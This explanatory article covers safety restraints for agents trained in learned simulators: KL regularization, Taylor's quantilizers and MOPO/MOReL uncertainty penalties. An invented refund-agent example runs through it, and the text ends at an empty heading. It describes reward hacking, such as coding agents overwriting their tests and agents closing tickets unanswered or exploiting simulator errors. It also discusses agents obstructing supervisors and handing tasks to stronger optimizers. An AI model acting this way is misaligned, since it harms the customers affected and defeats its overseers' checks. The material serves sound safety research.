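# Staying close to reference behavior as a safety measure for agents trained in learned simulators

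## Training an agent in a learned simulator and two ways to restrain it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, improves by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that rates the result. The agent's policy is the rule that gives each available action a probability in each state. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the standard notation of s for a state, a for an action, r for a reward and π for a policy. Training changes the policy to increase the average total reward over an episode, which is one run from start to finish.

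Trial and error in the real world can be slow, expensive or dangerous. In their paper on *MOPO*, a method for training policies from recorded data, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) mention driving and healthcare as fields where the cost of live trials holds reinforcement learning back. A learned simulator, also called a world model, offers a way around this. Engineers train it on recorded interactions to predict what an environment will do next. The agent practices on these predictions and uses the real environment only after training, or occasionally during it.

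### Simulators for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the actions, such as clicking a link, running a command, editing a file or writing to a customer. In *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) survey the simulators that developers now build for such agents. They call a simulator a "text world model" if it takes a state and a proposed action and returns the result as text, such as a web page, terminal output, a software service's response or a user's reply. Work on these simulators has grown quickly since 2025.

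Developers can build learned simulators by fine-tuning a language model on recorded triples of state, action and next state, or by prompting an existing model to simulate the environment without further training. They can also have a language model write a program that runs as the environment, which works well where the rules are fixed and poorly where they depend on broad knowledge of the world. Fine-tuning needs more recorded data when the environment is more open. According to the survey, simulators of closed text games stop improving at about 20,000 recorded trajectories (a trajectory is the sequence of actions and observations in one episode), while simulators of software tools were still improving at 160,000. WebWorld, a simulator of websites, learned from 1.06 million trajectories of real browsing.

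Much of the difficulty comes from delayed consequences. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes a file named report.txt. The command may print nothing, but an attempt to read the file many turns later has to fail, so the simulator must keep track of the deletion even though no earlier output showed it.

The reasons for accepting this difficulty are mostly practical. Live websites respond slowly, block automated visitors and rarely behave the same way twice. *MintAct* (2026), a project on agents that operate software by sight, avoids these problems by using recorded sites and synthetic sites written in code, neither of which requires a learned simulator. This approach doesn't work for a company's internal systems when outsiders can't obtain the code or data behind them. Logs of past use are often still available, and Long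 and colleagues build their simulator from such logs alone. Other systems are open to inspection but unsuitable for practice because a wrong action cannot be undone.

Training in a simulator can also produce better agents than training in the real environment. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) trained a single simulator on more than 10 million trajectories to cover seven kinds of environment, including web search, command-line terminals, software repositories and Android phones. On WideSearch, a test of gathering information from the web, an agent trained on the simulated search engine reached 50.3% within 60 training steps, compared with 45.6% for an agent trained on a live search engine.

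The comparison needs some care because the team had instructed the simulator to withhold complete answers from its search results. This led agents trained in the simulator to open full pages more often, from 2.5 to 4.0 times per trajectory, while agents trained on the live engine did so less often, from 2.5 to 1.5. On Tool Decathlon, which covers 32 software applications, simulated training without such instructions lowered the score slightly, from 32.4 to 31.5, while training with them raised it to 36.1.

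Customer service is a common setting for this kind of work. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes τ-bench, a widely used benchmark in which a language model plays a customer of an airline or a shop. The agent talks to the customer, uses tools to look up and change records, and earns the reward only if the database ends in the expected state. In a case from *EIBench* (2026), a simulated customer demands a full refund 35 days after a purchase and threatens to leave bad reviews, although the shop's policy allows refunds only within 14 days. Before training, the agent repeated the policy at every turn and scored −0.81. After training, it acknowledged the customer's feelings, asked what was really wrong and offered a remedy that the policy permitted, and it scored +0.38.

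### Three sources of trouble

Training moves a policy toward whatever scores best in the simulator. That score can be misleading if the simulator predicts wrongly or the reward omits something. Even with an accurate simulator and a correctly measured reward, the best-scoring strategy may be one that nobody considered and that the designers would immediately reject.

Wrong predictions are the most familiar of these problems. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows a robot arm that grasps an object in the simulator's generated video but fails to grasp it in reality. The paper traces such mismatches to two causes. First, the simulator bases each prediction on its own earlier output, so small errors grow. Second, training changes the policy, and the agent's actions become less like those in the simulator's training data, which makes the simulator's predictions less accurate. If the simulator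 then predicts a success that would not have happened in reality, training reinforces the actions that led to it.

Even a small error rate adds up over many steps. Li and colleagues cite single-step accuracy of about 99% for fine-tuned simulators of simple text games. If errors were independent, such a simulator would complete only about 61% of 50-step episodes without a mistake. Open-ended environments are much harder to simulate. The Qwen Team's larger simulator scored 58.71 out of 100 for fidelity across its seven domains, the highest in the comparison, and 37.82 on web search. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, report that language-model simulators typically invent facts, contradict themselves and silently lose track of the state, all of which corrupt the reward.

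An agent can exploit such faults without the training curves showing any problem. *LOGIGEN* (2026) compared training against two simulated users, one whose replies were nearly uniform and one whose replies varied. The agent trained with the uniform user received higher rewards sooner, which would normally indicate better learning. Evaluation across different models showed that its real competence had fallen, because it had learned phrasings that drew favorable replies from one simulator.

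An incomplete reward causes trouble even when every prediction is right. Almost any reward that a computer can calculate is a proxy reward, meaning it captures only part of what its designers want. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) defines reward hacking as exploiting weaknesses in the reward specification instead of solving the intended task, and mentions coding agents that overwrite the tests meant to check their work. Designers respond by adding terms to the reward for faults they have thought of. *SENTINEL* (2026), which trains an agent for retail customer service, deducts 0.5 when the agent changes a record before authenticating the customer as the policy requires, 0.1 for a badly formed tool call, and 0.15 for each identical call in a row. It also deducts a small amount for long responses.

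The remaining problem is faults that nobody had thought of. An unforeseen strategy is a high-scoring way of acting that the designers did not consider and that people or existing systems almost never use. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, looked for such strategies in 72 simulated regulatory settings. They took 32 of these from real regulations and removed the amendments that legislators, regulators or companies had later added to close loopholes. They then trained a language model to score well under the old rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. Its strategies matched 61.25% of the removed amendments.

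In one setting the model played an air traveler who earned a point for each dollar saved and fifty points for arriving. Its plan included booking a cheaper flight to a more distant city and getting off at the stopover, carrying only hand luggage so that no bag would continue to the final city, and leaving frequent-flyer accounts off the booking. The plan earned its points by actually saving money and getting the traveler to the destination, but it conflicted with nine of the ten rules that airlines had since adopted.

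The experimenters checked whether the model was only exploiting errors in the simulator. Human reviewers accepted 89.8% of a sample of the simulator's readings of the model's plans, and the model could not reliably tell which of two plans the simulator would score higher. Prediction error may still account for part of the result, since the reviewers rejected about a tenth of the readings, but it is a poor explanation for loopholes that people had already used in the real world.

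One could class all of this as incomplete reward, since a reward that penalized the harm would have removed the incentive. The remedy differs in practice, though, because designers can add a term for something they know the reward omits, but not for a strategy they haven't thought of. Liu and colleagues tried closing loopholes one at a time as the model found them, but in runs ten times the usual length the model kept finding more. A better simulator doesn't help either, because it just predicts the strategy's high score more accurately.

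The hidden cost of a strategy is the amount by which its simulated reward exceeds its true value, whatever the cause. An agent's designers see the simulated reward but usually learn the hidden cost after deployment.

### Two restraints

Behavior regularization limits how far the agent may depart from a reference policy, which can be the conduct of human demonstrators, the behavior in a set of logs, or a model trained to imitate either. Writing π₀ for the reference policy, the agent's objective becomes:

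maximize E[r(s, a)] − λ · D(π ‖ π₀)

E[r(s, a)] is the average reward under the agent's policy, D measures the divergence between the two policies, and λ sets the price of each unit of divergence. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models from human judgments, gives the same general form, reward minus λ times a regularizer. The most popular regularizer as of 2026 is the KL divergence, the average log-ratio between the agent's and the reference policy's probabilities, taken over what the agent does:

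D(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) · ln[π(a) / π₀(a)]

The logarithm makes the penalty larger when the agent favors actions that the reference policy rarely takes. If the agent always takes an action that the reference policy takes one time in a hundred, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6. If the reference policy takes that action one time in a million, the divergence is about 13.8. Other designs replace the penalty with a limit. A quantilizer goes further by sampling from the top fraction q of the reference policy's actions, ranked by expected reward.

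An uncertainty penalty leaves the reference policy out and changes the reward itself. Yu and colleagues replace r with:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here u is an estimate of how wrong the simulator may be about the outcome of action a in state s. The method's theory requires u to be at least as large as the simulator's true error everywhere. In practice developers have to estimate that error, often from ensemble disagreement, which is the spread among the predictions of several separately trained models. The λ here converts uncertainty into units of reward. It is unrelated to the λ that sets the weight on divergence, so a sensible value for one can't be used to choose the other.

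The divergence penalty is based on how often the reference policy would take an action, regardless of the simulator's accuracy. The uncertainty penalty depends on the simulator, so an action that no person has ever taken gets no extra penalty if the simulator can predict its result. Yu and colleagues wanted the agent to have this freedom. They argue that recorded behavior is usually not the best available and that the new task may differ from the one in the records, so an agent that can never leave the records loses much of what training could give it.

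Researchers usually justify both restraints as protection against errors in a learned model. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives two reasons for staying close to a reference policy. One is that a model of human preferences is more accurate for the kind of responses the reference policy produces. The other is that in some situations the solution must stay close to a policy already known to be safe. The second reason would hold even with a perfect simulator, because it depends only on what people know about the reference policy.

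How much protection a KL penalty gives depends heavily on its coefficient, which is 0.001 in *SENTINEL*. If the penalty and the reward are in the same units, an agent that shifted completely to an action with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy would lose only about 0.014 in reward, less than a tenth of the deduction for repeating a tool call once. In the loophole experiments, Liu, Mou and colleagues added a KL penalty in three of their settings, and it changed the discovery of loopholes only marginally. They count a loophole as discovered if any strategy found during training exploits it, however rarely the finished agent would do so. The result is therefore evidence against relying on a KL penalty to stop a search from finding bad strategies, and weaker evidence about how often a restrained agent acts on them.

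### A constructed example: the refund agent

The following example and its numbers are invented. A company trains an agent in a learned simulator to handle refund requests, using a proxy reward that depends largely on how many tickets the agent closes. For each ticket, the agent chooses one of four strategies. The reference policy is how the company's human staff handled tickets in the past.

| Strategy | Reference probability | Simulated reward | Ensemble disagreement | True value |
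|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the usual procedure | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| B: a more thorough procedure | 0.099 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| C: closing tickets unanswered | 0.0009 | 1.00 | 0.02 | −9 |
| D: a form that the simulator wrongly accepts | 0.0001 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0 |

Strategy B is the improvement the company hopes training will find. Some staff already work this way, and it is better than the usual procedure. Strategy D exploits an error in the simulator, which wrongly predicts that the form will go through. The real payment system rejects it, and the customer gets nothing. The company did not foresee Strategy C. The simulator correctly predicts that the tickets will close, and the reward counts them correctly, but customers who were owed money never hear back. The ensemble's predictions vary less for C than for any other strategy, because closing a ticket is a simple operation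 with a predictable result.

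## What staying close to a reference policy guarantees

Strategies C and D both score higher in the simulator than anything the company's staff normally do. The usual argument for keeping an agent close to reference behavior applies only to D, where the simulator is wrong. A second argument, which Jessica Taylor made in 2015, also applies to C, because staying close limits the expected harm from rare strategies no matter why they score high.

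### Closeness as protection against error

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent from a fixed set of logs. The agent usually learns a value estimate, a prediction of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. The data keep this estimate roughly right for actions that appear in the logs, but for other actions it is an extrapolation that may be too high or too low. Training moves the policy toward the actions whose estimates are too high. Because the agent can't try these actions in the real environment, it never sees the poor results that would correct the estimates. The errors also spread to earlier states, whose estimates build on those for later states.

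Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared ways of preventing this by penalizing departure from the logged behavior. For each of four simulated robots, they trained a policy partway, added different kinds of noise to its actions, and recorded five logs of a million steps each. The scores below are averages over the five logs, and higher is better. One unrestrained run on the Ant robot diverged and counts as zero.

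| Robot | Partly trained policy, no noise | Imitation of the logs | Training with no restraint | Training with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,241 | 1,251 | −918 | 2,561 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,206 | 3,908 | 5,883 | 6,169 |
| Hopper | 1,202 | 559 | 453 | 2,389 |
| Walker2d | 1,439 | 1,205 | 140 | 3,096 |

The penalized agent beat both imitation and the partly trained policy on every robot. Training without the penalty failed on three of the four. On the fourth, HalfCheetah, it did almost as well as penalized training, presumably because the value estimates there were already good enough.

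The four divergences that Wu and colleagues tried performed about equally well. The strength of the penalty mattered much more, and they chose it by testing the trained agents in the real environment. A developer who has only logs can't tune the penalty this way. Wu and colleagues also checked whether the agent's own value estimates could have guided the choice, but these were a poor indicator of real performance.

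This argument for closeness weakens as the estimates improve. A perfect simulator would predict that the form in Strategy D fails, so a designer who cared only about prediction error could drop the penalty. The refund agent would then choose Strategy C and close tickets unanswered.

### Taylor's quantilizer

Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), started from the problem of incomplete goals. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, gives the example of an agent that is meant to make money on the stock market but whose goal doesn't mention avoiding a market crash. If the agent looks for the best possible plan, it may cause a crash.

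An older idea is to settle for a plan that is good enough. A satisficer, in Herbert Simon's 1956 sense, takes the first action whose value exceeds a threshold. Researchers now use "mild optimization" for the general aim of building agents that pursue a goal without pushing it to an extreme. Satisficing alone doesn't achieve this, because an extreme plan also passes the threshold and the definition gives the agent no reason to avoid it.

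A quantilizer chooses among the good plans at random, in proportion to how often the reference policy would choose them. It works as follows:

1. Rank all available actions by expected reward.
2. Starting from the top, keep actions until their combined probability under the reference policy reaches q. If the last action would take the total past q, keep only the part of its probability that fits.
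3. Divide the kept probabilities by q so that they add up to 1, and draw an action from the result.

With q = 1, the agent imitates the reference policy. As q approaches zero, it always takes the highest-scoring action that the reference policy ever takes.

The guarantee follows in two lines. Write π_q for the quantilizer's policy. Step 3 divides each kept probability by q, and every other action gets zero, so for every action:

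π_q(a) ≤ π₀(a) / q

No action becomes more than 1/q times likelier than it was under the reference policy. Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, and assume that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives:

Σ π_q(a) · c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ π₀(a) · c(a)

A quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the reference policy. A 0.1-quantilizer can therefore have at most ten times the expected hidden cost of the people whose behavior it draws on, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most a hundred times.

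The proof doesn't depend on the simulator's accuracy. The simulator affects only the ranking in step 1, and a bad ranking makes the agent less useful without changing the bound. The bound also holds whatever the cause of the hidden cost, and the designers don't need to know which actions are costly. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. The person picking will very likely get a good apple, even if they can't recognize a bad one.

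The quantilizer also achieves the highest simulated reward of any policy with this guarantee. If a policy made one action more than 1/q times as likely as the reference policy does, the bound would fail if the entire hidden cost fell on that action. A policy that meets the bound for every possible hidden cost must therefore keep each action within the 1/q limit. Within that limit, simulated reward is highest when the top-ranked actions get as much probability as the limit allows and the rest get none, which is how a quantilizer assigns probability.

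### The refund agent as a quantilizer

Strategy C has a hidden cost of 10, Strategy D has a hidden cost of 1.2, and A and B have none. The staff rarely use C or D, so their average hidden cost per ticket is 0.0009 × 10 + 0.0001 × 1.2 = 0.00912. The table shows what happens as q shrinks.

| q | A | B | C | D | Simulated reward | Hidden cost | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the staff) | 90% | 9.9% | 0.09% | 0.01% | 0.620 | 0.00912 | 0.611 |
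| 0.1 | 0 | 99% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0.802 | 0.0912 | 0.711 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.822 | 0.912 | −0.09 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 90% | 10% | 1.02 | 9.12 | −8.1 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |

At q = 0.1, the two bad strategies are ten times as common as they were among the staff, the most the bound allows. The agent still does better than the staff because it uses the thorough procedure on nearly every ticket. At q = 0.001, the agent no longer uses the thorough procedure and closes nine tickets in ten without an answer. The bound still holds, but it now allows a thousand times the harm the staff caused, which is a lot even though the staff caused little.

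The last row is less bad than the one above it only because the top-scoring strategy happens to be fairly harmless. If C and D swapped ranks, an agent with a very small q would close every ticket unanswered.

The simulated reward rises at every step down the table, so a developer who watched only that number would keep lowering q. *Embedded Agency* criticizes quantilizers in general because lowering q appears to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly without warning. It also raises the problem of how to estimate the reference policy's average error. In the refund example, an auditor who checked a thousand of the staff's tickets would have about a 41% chance of finding no case of Strategy C, and might then conclude that the staff's hidden cost was close to zero.

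Best-of-N sampling, which developers already use, draws N candidate answers from a model and keeps the highest-scoring one. The chance that a given answer appears among N draws is at most N times its probability in a single draw, so best-of-N also obeys Taylor's bound, with N in place of 1/q. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that as such selection gets stronger, true reward can improve up to a threshold and then decline.

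Choosing among several high-scoring candidates, instead of always taking the top one, can help. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. As the number of candidates grew, selection increasingly favored those whose predicted scores were too optimistic. With 75 candidates, spreading the choice over several high scorers raised the rate of safely completed tasks to about 8 or 9 percentage points above the unsteered model's 43.8%. Spreading it very widely lost most of that gain.

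### What the demonstrations have to show

The proof assumes that hidden cost is never negative, which means no action is better than its simulated reward suggests. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out what happens without this assumption. Carey splits an action's true value into the reward the agent can see and an omitted part, which may be positive or negative. The omitted part is hidden cost with the sign reversed.

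A teacher may leave something out of the reward as long as the demonstrations make up for it. Demonstrations are k-adequate if the omitted part of the reward averages at least −k over the demonstrators' behavior. For example, a company can leave "answer the customer" out of the reward if its staff nearly always answer.

A low average hidden cost can be misleading, though, because hidden benefits can offset hidden harms. Suppose that the usual procedure, Strategy A, has a small benefit that the reward misses, so that its true value is 0.61 instead of 0.60. The staff use A on 90% of tickets, which adds 0.009 to their average true value and cancels almost all of the harm from C. Their average hidden cost falls from 0.00912 to 0.00012. But the 0.1-quantilizer never uses A, so its hidden cost is still 0.0912. That is 760 times the staff's average, while the simple bound would allow at most ten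 times.

Carey's version of the guarantee allows for this by putting a cap on the omitted reward. If the demonstrations are k-adequate and no action has omitted reward above c, then:

expected true value ≥ expected simulated reward − k/q − c · (1 − q)/q

In the altered example, k is 0.00012, c is 0.01 and q is 0.1, so the two deductions are 0.0012 and 0.09. They add up to 0.0912, which is exactly the quantilizer's loss. Without a cap on unrecorded benefits, an enormous benefit in the actions that the quantilizer drops could offset an enormous harm in the ones it keeps, and the guarantee would no longer hold. An auditor can avoid this problem by adding up the harms in the reference behavior without subtracting unrecorded benefits.

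Other assumptions favor other policies. If omitted harm has a limit but omitted benefit does not, either pure imitation or plain optimization has the best guarantee, depending on the numbers, and a quantilizer's is worse. The first assumption makes sense for tasks where mistakes do little harm. If neither has a limit, only imitation has any guarantee. MIRI's announcement mentions Taylor's related finding that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. Omitted benefit is probably limited for refund tickets, since a single ticket can do only so much unrecorded good, but it may not be for decisions with large and lasting side effects.

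Carey also proved that a policy has no guarantee if it ever takes an action that the demonstrators never take, because the loss from that action could be any size. This matters when actions are continuous, such as the angle of a robot's joint, because each exact angle has probability zero. So methods that pick the single action with the best weighted sum of reward and similarity to the demonstrations have no such guarantee in continuous settings.

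### Experiments with quantilizers

The earliest tests, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), placed an agent on a small grid where most squares gave a reward of 0.1. Between one and four good squares gave 0.9, and one corrupt square appeared to give 1 but actually gave 0. An ordinary learning agent went to the corrupt square and stayed there. With four good squares, its observed reward averaged 0.92, but its true reward averaged 0.009. A quantilizer that picked at random among squares with high observed reward had about the same observed average, but its true reward averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on its threshold.

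With a single good square, the quantilizer's true average was only 0.05 to 0.38. Its results also varied widely between runs, because a run that picked the corrupt square stayed on it. Picking at random helps when good high-scoring options outnumber bad ones, and the experiment had no human behavior to make the bad ones rarer.

Everitt and colleagues also explain why choosing at random among whole policies can fail. A corrupt state may be easy to reach by many routes, and every policy that passes through it scores well. A random draw from the top-scoring policies will then usually pick one that visits that state. A reference policy based on human behavior avoids this if people seldom visit the state, because the bound depends on how often they visit it, not on how many routes lead there.

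Carey tested quantilizers built on human demonstrations in three games, each with a flawed proxy reward:

- **Mountain Car.** A car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley and reach a finish line. The proxy rewarded being far to the right, so the optimized agent stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing.
- **Hopper.** A one-legged robot has to hop forward. The proxy rewarded leaning forward, and the optimized agent leaned until it fell over.
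- **Video Pinball.** The proxy was the game's own score. The true reward subtracted a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers, a trick that scores points indefinitely, and the optimized agent used it.

To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the recorded games by proxy reward and trained a network to imitate only the top fraction, q. There were 901 recorded games for Mountain Car, 3,835 for Hopper and 380 for Video Pinball. The paper's methods section gives values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but its results also cover 0.1 and 0.01.

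The quantilizers achieved higher true reward than the optimized agents in all three games. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer also did substantially better than plain imitation, but quantilizers with larger q did not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

The Video Pinball result is the most awkward for the theory because Video Pinball is the only one of the three games where omitted reward has a cap, and so the only one where Carey's guarantee applies. The small number of recordings may partly explain the result. The top 1% of 380 games is about four games, too few to learn much from, whereas the top 1% of the Hopper recordings is about 38. Lowering q in Video Pinball did not even raise the proxy score consistently, which suggests that the trained networks were poor copies of the intended quantilizers. The experiments support the claim that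 staying near human behavior avoids gross exploitation of a bad reward, but they give only one case in which quantilizing beat simply copying people.

A quantilizer can also choose among plans inside a learned simulator. Carey writes that Mishra, Abbeel and Mordatch independently arrived at the same method in 2017 for planning in a learned model, though they did little analysis of why it worked. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page still describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design someone could build.

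### Many choices in a row

The bound covers only one choice. If an agent quantilizes each of T choices separately, a particular sequence of actions can become (1/q)^T times more likely than under the reference policy. According to MIRI, Taylor's paper shows that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

Suppose that the thorough procedure in the refund example needs a manager's signature, and that ten such tickets in a row would bring the department to a halt. The staff use the procedure on 9.9% of tickets, so they would use it ten times in a row about once in eleven billion sequences of ten tickets. The 0.1-quantilizer uses it on 99% of tickets, so it does this in 90% of sequences. That is ten billion times as often, even though the quantilizer stays within the factor-of-ten limit on each ticket. The harm comes from repeating a good action more times in a row than the staff ever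 happened to.

The problem goes away if hidden costs add up across choices. The staff's expected hidden cost over 100 tickets is then 0.912, and the quantilizer's is still at most ten times that, or 9.12. Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) extends this to environments where each action affects the next state. Kosoy replaces the unknown cost with an unknown penalty in the reward at each step, and shows that a computer can find the best policy under this constraint in polynomial time, so this is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. The method assumes that costs add up, which is not true of the run of ten signatures.

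Another possibility is to quantilize once over the agent's behavior for the entire episode. Every sequence of actions, including the run of ten, is then at most 1/q times as likely as in the staff's behavior, with no assumption about how costs combine. But the agent can no longer switch to the thorough procedure on every ticket, because the staff almost never work that way for a whole episode and a single factor of 1/q is too small to make it common. A designer therefore has to choose between limiting each action separately, which allows some harmful combinations, and limiting the whole episode, which also rules out consistent improvement.

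### How much search a quantilizer allows

Some critics argue that quantilizing only weakens the agent. If we draw strategies at random from the reference policy and number them, we should find one from the top fraction q within about 1/q draws, and writing down its number takes about log₂(1/q) bits. An optimizer that could communicate only that many bits, plus a constant, could therefore score about as well as the quantilizer on any goal. The critics conclude that quantilizing adds nothing to the older proposal of restricting what an AI system can output, which many safety researchers had already found unsatisfactory.

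The two can earn the same amount of reward, but they may not do the same amount of harm. Whether they do depends on what the bits select from. If each string of bits picks out a random draw from human behavior, the bit-limited optimizer is doing best-of-N sampling and the bound on harm still applies. If the optimizer can use its bits to write a short computer program, the bound doesn't apply, because a short program can describe behavior that no person has ever shown.

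Counting bits also helps explain the refund example. Singling out Strategy B from the staff's behavior takes about 3.3 bits, and singling out C takes about 10. At q = 0.1 the agent has 3.3 bits of selection, which is enough to find the improvement, B, but too few to reliably reach the harmful shortcut, C. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about capability in general. It proves that, under certain conditions, a very capable agent with a fixed goal about outcomes leads to catastrophe, and that limiting its capability by the right amount both prevents this and yields valuable results.

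Marklund and colleagues assume, as one of their conditions, that simple or random behavior is safe and that danger comes from extraordinary competence. The refund example breaks this condition, because closing a ticket unanswered takes no competence. That action is hard for the 0.1-quantilizer to reach because the staff seldom take it, so the protection here comes from the reference policy and not from weakness as such.

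Limiting selection also reduces performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says the benefits of quantilizers are unlikely to justify their drawbacks, because they restrict the agent's planning everywhere, including where there is no danger. How much performance is lost depends on how much of the available improvement people already achieve. Everitt and colleagues discuss a boat-racing game in which an agent learned to circle endlessly and collect points without finishing. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so they expect a quantilizer could give up roughly that much score and choose among many ways of winning the race.

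The limit that protects against harmful new behavior also applies to useful new behavior. If staff had a one-in-a-million chance of using a new and better refund procedure, a 0.1-quantilizer would use it at most once in 100,000 tickets. Arbital's *Mild optimization* page raises a similar doubt about long-term goals, since a quantilizer would tend to fall short of good outcomes that are very unlikely on the present course.

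### Conflict with people, and agents that build other agents

An agent that needs only a limited result may still have reason to come into conflict with people. They could interrupt it, and most plans that score well may include preventing that. Choosing at random among those plans would then do little to avoid conflict.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) supports this concern with a formal result that covers quantilizers as well as optimizers. The result assumes a uniform reference, which makes every option equally likely, so power-gaining options are chosen more often if there are more of them. A reference policy taken from human staff instead weights options by how often the staff choose them. The quantilizer would then obstruct a supervisor at most 1/q times as often as the staff do, however many ways of doing so exist. This protection fails if the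 staff often stall customers or evade supervision, since the quantilizer would keep that behavior and could make it more common.

The agent might also hand its task to something more dangerous. A satisficer might do this because building a powerful optimizer is an effective way to get a good enough result. MIRI replies that a quantilizer will rarely do so if such delegation is very unlikely under the reference policy. Arbital's page describes this restraint, which covers both building an optimizer and rewriting oneself as one, as the most important idea in quantilizing.

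This protection is weaker for software agents than for refund clerks. Programmers often write scripts that search for the highest-scoring setting, and they launch automated training runs, so delegating to an optimizer would be fairly common in logs of their work. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no particular reason to make its successors quantilizers. The factor of 1/q limits how often it builds another agent, but not how that agent then behaves.

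## What a penalty on model uncertainty guarantees and where it stops

An uncertainty penalty lets the agent use good strategies that people almost never use, while a quantilizer largely rules these out. But with the penalty, the designers depend on a good estimate of how wrong the simulator is, and they give up protection against harmful strategies whose outcomes the simulator predicts correctly.

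### Two methods from 2020

Two groups developed such penalties at about the same time. MOPO, the method of Yu and colleagues, works as follows:

1. Train several neural networks on the logs. Given a state and an action, each network predicts the next state and the reward, along with a standard deviation that shows how widely it expects the outcome to vary.
2. Start from a state in the logs and let the agent act for a few steps in the simulator.
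3. At each step, subtract λ times the uncertainty estimate from the predicted reward.
4. Improve the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, and repeat from step 2.

The uncertainty estimate is the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts. It differs from ensemble disagreement because it is high even when every network predicts the same wide range of outcomes.

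In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) train four networks from different random starting points and measure disagreement as the largest distance between any two of their predictions. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the state and action count as unknown, and the simulator moves the agent to HALT, a state it can't leave and where it receives a large negative reward. The reward is unchanged everywhere else.

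Yu and colleagues see an advantage in the softer version because it lets the agent take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. Both designs remain in use. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines them in a common framework, and *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends simulated episodes when they enter uncertain regions, but without the large negative reward.

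### The guarantee

Let η(π) be the total reward that a policy π earns in the real environment and η̂(π) the total it earns in the simulator. Both totals give later rewards less weight, by a discount factor γ slightly below 1 for each step. Yu and colleagues start from an exact expression for the difference:

η̂(π) − η(π) = γ · Ê[G(s, a)]

G(s, a) is the difference in average value between the next states that the simulator predicts and those that actually follow. The value of a state is the reward the policy would collect from there on in the real environment. Ê is the sum of G over everything the policy does in the simulator, with the same discounting.

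Nobody can calculate G without knowing the real environment, but it has a limit. If no single reward is larger than r_max, no state is worth more than r_max/(1 − γ). G is then at most r_max/(1 − γ) times the distance between the predicted and actual distributions of next states. Suppose that u is at least as large as this distance for every state and action. Setting λ = γ · r_max/(1 − γ) gives:

η(π) ≥ Ê[r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)]

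The penalized reward in the simulator is a lower bound on the reward in the real environment. The bound holds for every policy, so training can search over all policies without selecting one that scores well only because of the simulator's mistakes.

The guarantee also limits how much real reward the agent can lose because of the penalty. For any policy, the simulator's estimate of total reward is off by at most λ times the policy's accumulated uncertainty, and the penalty subtracts that same amount from the estimate. The trained agent's real reward is therefore at least that of any other policy minus twice that policy's penalty. The simulator should be fairly accurate for the behavior in its own training data, so the agent should do at least about as well as that behavior.

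The theoretical penalty is large. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, λ is 99, so an error of 0.01 in the distribution of next states incurs a penalty of 0.99, nearly the best possible reward for a step. In practice, Yu and colleagues tune λ, partly because their u is not the distance in the theorem. They write that their u "lacks theoretical guarantees" but works well enough in their experiments.

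Kidambi and colleagues prove a similar bound, in which simulated performance can exceed real performance by at most an allowance for remaining errors. If α is the largest error in the known region, the main part of this allowance is 2γ · r_max · α/(1 − γ)². With the same numbers as before, this is 19,800α. Total rewards can range only from −100 to 100, so the guarantee rules nothing out unless α is below about 0.01. In their experiments, however, performance in the penalized simulator never substantially exceeded real performance, whereas training without the safeguard could deteriorate after a few hundred rounds.

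The reward in both theorems is the one the agent trains on. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that MOPO and MOReL both assume the reward function is known. Yu and colleagues extend their theory to a learned reward by treating it as part of the next state, so u must also cover errors in predicting it. This extension applies only to the recorded reward. If that reward is a proxy that omits a harm, predicting it correctly still satisfies the theorem. Yu and colleagues list reward design as a separate challenge.

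### Better strategies that the logs lack

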